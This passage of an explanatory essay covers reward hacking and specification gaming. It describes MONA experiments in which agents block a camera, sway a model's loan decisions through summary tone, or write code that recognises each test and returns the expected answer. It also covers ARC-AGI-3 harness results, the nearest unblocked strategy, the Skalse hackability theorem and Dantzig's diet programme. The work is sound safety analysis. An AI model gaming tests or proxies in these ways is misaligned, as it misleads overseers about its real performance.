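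A separate test suggests that MONA can remove the hack from an agent that already uses it, as well as keep agents from finding it. The researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and in the best of three runs, training with MONA made it stop.

MONA depends heavily on where the approval comes from, because approval based on outcomes can bring back the incentive that MONA removes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

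MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits in one step. In the programming task, a step is a reply of up to 4,096 tokens, which is long enough for a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. How much a one-step horizon limits an agent therefore depends on how much the agent can do in a step, just as the size of an action set depends on what counts as a primitive action.

The researchers designed all three environments to be simple and to contain a multi-step hack, and they told the programming agent to act like a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but agents trained with either method did not settle on collusion, so the comparison was inconclusive.

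MONA would also make agents less likely to find good strategies that people don't expect. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to use MONA to train an agent to play a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, because human experts did not see the move's value in advance. They do not recommend MONA for current systems in general, and describe it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

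### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which players have a fixed interface but no information about the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game offers some of seven inputs: five keys, an undo action and a click on a cell. Counting a click on each cell as a separate action gives up to 5 + 1 + 4,096 = 4,102 primitive actions. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed does not matter.

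Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, counts 183 levels in the public games, or about seven per game.

The score compares the number of actions a player takes, a, with a human baseline, h. The score for a completed level is

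S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 to 5 and total 15, so an agent that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 per cent. To save money, the foundation normally stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

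The foundation recruited 486 members of the public for its tests, and ten people tried each game. When it says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten completed every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it represents a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent, on the private games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one *harness* and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can carry over from one turn to the next.

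The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries over only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's own developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. Astra had the same inputs and games in both cases:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
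|:--|:-:|:-:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

### Inference, search or memory

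Astra may have improved on earlier models by working out the rules better, by searching better for a plan once it knew them, or by remembering more of what it had learned. The total score does not show which, because it counts actions the same way whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan.

Comparing the two harnesses provides the best evidence that memory affects the score. With the same model, games and actions, changing what carried over between turns raised the score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the reasoning effort. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a similar change, retaining reasoning and condensing history, tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

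However, the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves may contain observations, conclusions about the rules, and unfinished plans. A model that loses this reasoning has to use its notes to infer the rules again and make a new plan. The harness comparison therefore shows that access to earlier work matters a great deal, but it does not show which part matters most.

Memory features also can't explain the difference between the two models on the same harness. TNW reports that Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness and Astra scored 62.7. Astra might write better notes, which is partly a matter of memory, but writing good notes also requires understanding the game. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact notation for a game's objects, rules and planned moves, and that its notes were more precise than other models'.

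Action counts are some evidence of better inference. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that tried inputs blindly would be very unlikely to do that in a game it had never seen. ARC Prize found that once the strongest models seem to understand a game, they usually finish it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI agents to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

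An agent can save actions by searching internally. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score does not penalize computation. An agent that has worked out the rules can consider thousands of sequences and play only the shortest one it finds. A person who knows the rules equally well but thinks only a few moves ahead would use more actions.

When Astra had tools for running code, it did both kinds of work openly. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats these results separately because they measure the model and its tools together, and the human testers had no such tools.

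Perception may also be a factor, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that it matters more than planning in these games. In an experiment before launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a version of one game without a harness, and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University that let it use Python to look through its history. The foundation took this as evidence that reading the grid was not what limited the model. But code can also help a model extract objects and positions from 4,096 cells, so the result does not rule out a problem with perception. On another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

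A more informative experiment would give some agents the rules in advance, so that they only had to plan. Others could receive a perfect record of everything they had seen, or a search program that works with whatever rules they infer. The foundation already compares the number of actions people take on their first attempt with an estimate of the fewest needed by someone who knows the rules, and attributes the difference to exploration. Having agents replay completed levels would help too. Inference would be the more likely bottleneck for an agent that needed many actions on its first attempt but few on its second, and planning would be for one that needed many both times.

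## Removing actions compared with ruling out plans

A designer who dislikes what an agent does can delete one of its primitive actions or rule out some of its plans. Suppose an agent has to get from the top-left cell of a 5 × 5 grid to the bottom-right cell. A shortest path takes four moves right and four moves down, in any order, so there are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

shortest paths. After four moves, each of them crosses the diagonal that joins the other two corners. The numbers of paths through the diagonal's five cells are 1, 16, 36, 16 and 1, and the cell with 36 is the centre of the grid. If the designer wants to keep the agent out of the centre, these are the possible changes:

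| Change | Shortest paths left |
|:--|:-:|
| Close the centre cell | 34 |
| Delete "left" or "up" | 70 |
| Delete "right" or "down" | 0 |

Deleting "left" doesn't change the shortest paths, because none of them uses it. Deleting "right" keeps the agent out of the centre but also makes the goal unreachable. Closing the centre cell keeps the agent out and leaves the goal reachable, as the designer wanted, but 32 of the 34 remaining paths pass through a cell that touches the centre at a corner. If the designer's aim was to avoid waking someone asleep in the middle of the room, the agent's noise will probably still wake them.

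Deleting an action fails here because the agent enters the centre using the same moves it uses everywhere else. It also fails in the boat race. A boat that could not steer left could still circle to the right, but it could not complete a course with a left-hand bend.

Deleting an action prevents an effect when that action is the only way to cause it. For example, an agent in a shooting game cannot shoot without the fire button. But the designer cannot tell whether an action is the only way from a list of actions alone, and has to know what else in the environment can cause the effect.

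### Patching a goal

In the main example of *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy and then rule out its bad plans one at a time. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it learns more about the world, it thinks of giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. Further penalties lead it to plan research into a drug that is not on any list, then to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise it.

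If Uᵢ is the AI's goal in round i and Pᵢ is the penalty the programmers add after seeing its plan, then

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

The best plan under the new goal is often the one most like the old plan that just escapes the penalty.

The "policy space" that expands in this story is the set of plans the AI can think of. The AI's primitive actions could stay the same throughout. Similarly, the 34 paths on the grid that avoid the centre existed before anyone closed it.

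The argument applies only if the AI searches for plans by their results, the domain is too complicated for the designer to describe every similar plan, and the designer cannot define exactly what counts as a good result. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition. If a program must avoid the middle square, a person can check that no other square works in almost the same way. Chess does not meet the third, because the designer can define winning exactly. Even so, if a weak chess program kept throwing away its queen on the right edge of the board, forbidding that might only lead it to throw the queen away on the left.

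Most of the essay's evidence comes from imagined cases like this. It also points out that when a law bans a profitable practice, people often switch to the nearest legal one, though it concedes that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. It recommends letting an AI choose only from approved kinds of strategy, rather than from everything not yet forbidden.

In the comments, a critic called Paul agrees that patching is hopeless but doubts that sensible engineers would try it. He takes the story as an argument against giving an AI an explicit goal to maximise, and says a design without one might not have the problem. Yudkowsky suspects that the alternatives, such as agents that seek a person's approval, will also turn out to maximise something once somebody works out the details.

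Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives a reason to expect the replacement plan to be strange as well, because the highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to be an extreme one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, observes that maximising some features of a solution tends to push all the unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, an AI told to produce as many smiling faces as possible would make each face as small as possible to fit more in.

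In another example, an AI has to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop because it gets more credit for more water. Its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines that flood the workshop. This rule restricts the AI's own movements, much as deleting an action would, but not what those movements set off. Rewarding the AI only for having at least four buckets of water in the cauldron does not help either, because it could still send more machines to refill the cauldron and raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

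### Which sets of policies are safe

These stories do not show that every patch must fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise version of the question. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average according to the designer's proxy, and J₂(π) the total according to the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

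J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the true and proxy rewards are a hackable pair, because the proxy scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, though cleaning those two rooms is worth more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms, because the proxy gives some choices of different value the same score but never scores a worse choice above a better one.

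That changes if the robot can choose at random. Compare two policies under the second proxy:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|:--|:-:|:-:|
| Clean only the attic, with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic with probability 0.5, and always the kitchen | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy. The robot has the same three rooms to clean, but there are more policies to compare.

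Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The reason is that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, counting later steps for less if the designer discounts them. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in these frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. When every small change in the action probabilities is allowed, some policy makes that shift.

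The result still holds if we keep only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues claim that every true reward has a proxy that ranks the policies differently without reversing any preference. They find it by gradually changing the reward until two policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in the theorem. If the set contains only two policies, a proxy that prefers one of them must either agree with the true reward or reverse its preference. The same problem arises whenever the frequencies F of all the policies lie on a single line, so the theorem has to exclude those sets.

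The first theorem holds for any finite environment with at least two actions, so it would still apply if an Atari agent's 18 actions were cut to two. Deleting actions can make a proxy safe in this strict sense only if the proxy and the true reward then agree completely about the remaining policies, or if one of the rewards values all those policies equally. For example, if a proxy's only error is rewarding jumping, deleting "jump" would solve the problem.

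The finite case guarantees that some safe proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may not be one. The Boat Race board has a finite number of plans, but its score is hackable:

| Plan for 20 steps | Score | Laps |
|:--|:-:|:-:|
| Walk clockwise throughout | 10 | 2.5 |
| Walk one lap, then push against a wall | −8 | 1 |
| Push against a wall throughout | −20 | 0 |
| Repeat the two-square loop | 10 | 0 |

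The loop scores higher than a single lap. If the designer allows only the first three plans, ranking them by score gives the same order as ranking them by number of laps, although the plans still use all four moves. A designer could enforce this limit by having the agent choose from a menu of three composite actions, but the agent then couldn't discover a good plan that the designer had left out.

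The definition is very strict. It counts tiny reversals, as well as good behaviour that the proxy undervalues and the agent is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they warn that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than some baseline policy. For example, a self-driving car would be hacking its reward if it did worse than typical human drivers.

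Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit the possible policies, limit the optimisation, or not optimise a reward at all. MONA's one-step training is one attempt to limit optimisation.

### A diet from a linear programme

Operations research uses mathematics to plan activities such as production, transport and staffing. One of its basic tools is the *linear programme*, which chooses numbers x₁, …, xₙ to maximise or minimise

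c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to limits that are also weighted sums. Once somebody has written the model, each setting of the variables has exactly one consequence in it, and the limits describe every permitted setting.

The permitted settings form a shape with flat sides. Extreme solutions are normal here because the best solution is at a corner of the shape, or along an edge or face that includes a corner (lecture notes, *LP Formulation and Geometry*).

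In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls the first large test of his method for solving linear programmes. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days looking for the cheapest adequate diet. The problem had 9 equations and 77 unknowns, so a corner solution has at most 9 unknowns above zero and at least 68 at zero. There are about 160 billion ways to choose 9 unknowns from 77. The cheapest diet cost $39.69 a year, only 24 cents less than the $39.93 diet the economist George Stigler had already found without the method.

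Dantzig's next diet was less predictable. In the early 1950s, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to eat whatever a linear programme recommended. It chose from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day, and maximised how full he would feel. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. He revised the model after each absurd menu:

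| The menu included | What Dantzig changed |
|:--|:--|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | Stopped counting vinegar as a food |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | Set a limit of three cubes |
| Two pounds of bran a day | Set a limit on bran |
| Two pounds of blackstrap molasses | Gave up, and followed his wife Anne's diet instead |

The vinegar appeared in the solution because a data source listed its water content as zero. The molasses replaced the bran because the two had similar nutritional contents. This replacement is a real example of the nearest unblocked strategy, unlike the imagined heroin story. The problem had a fixed list of decision variables, but its solutions still went beyond what Dantzig had foreseen.

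### The case for narrow interfaces

A sceptic about AI loopholes can draw a different lesson from the same story. On this view, solutions may be extreme, but they belong to a set that somebody has described, and a person looks at them before they take effect. Each of the programme's solutions was a list of foods and amounts. It could recommend an absurd meal, but it could not disguise the meal or persuade anyone to cook it, and Anne laughed at the vinegar before anyone bought any. NEOS Guide's *the diet problem* still advises readers to look at an "optimal" menu before eating it.

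Narrow interfaces also block many of the ways a program could affect the world. Arbital lists ways to win a real-world chess game outside the rules, such as bribing the opponent with candy, moving pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotaging the cameras. A program that can only send legal moves to a screen has no obvious way to do most of these, though it could still choose a move especially likely to fool a particular opponent. Arbital also makes an exception for an AI that can do nothing more complicated than report whether statements are provable in a standard system of mathematics.

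This is a good argument for narrow interfaces, but it depends on more than the number of actions. Computing the diet was safe because the output was readable and nothing happened until Dantzig ate it. If the same programme had automatically placed orders with a grocer, it might have bought the vinegar, even though its variables would have been the same.

Operations research is not limited to solutions that a person can read. Suppose a shop has between 0 and 99 crates in stock and orders between 0 and 9 more each evening. Even if the order depends only on the stock, the shop's ten primitive actions allow 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. A simple rule such as "order when stock falls below 20" would be easy to check, but the best policy for a larger problem may have no short description. Sequential decision problems like this belong to operations research as much as to AI. *Imperfect World Models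 are Exploitable* cites two 2005 papers from operations research journals on choosing policies when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Their remedy is to pick the policy with the best result in the worst case considered.

That literature exists because models describe only part of the world in which their solutions take effect. Dantzig's diet model had no limit on salt. When he tried four bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water, he had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no maximum because most people had the sense not to eat too much. In economics, the Lucas critique is a similar warning that a policy based on past behaviour may fail because people change their behaviour in response to it.

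*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem of Skalse and colleagues to errors of this kind, where the reward is correct but the transition function is wrong. If the rankings of all stochastic policies under the model and in reality differ, and neither ranking ties every policy, then some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders. An optimiser can therefore exploit an error in its model even when its designer has stated the goal perfectly.

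The size of the possible mistake depends on the horizon. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action, and let rewards range from 0 to 1 per step. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each if the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count after discounting, is at most

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

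With ε = 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, a model with δ = 0.01 is safe in this sense for 11 steps. To be safe for 101 steps, a model needs δ = 0.0001. A horizon about ten times as long therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate, even if the agent has very few actions.
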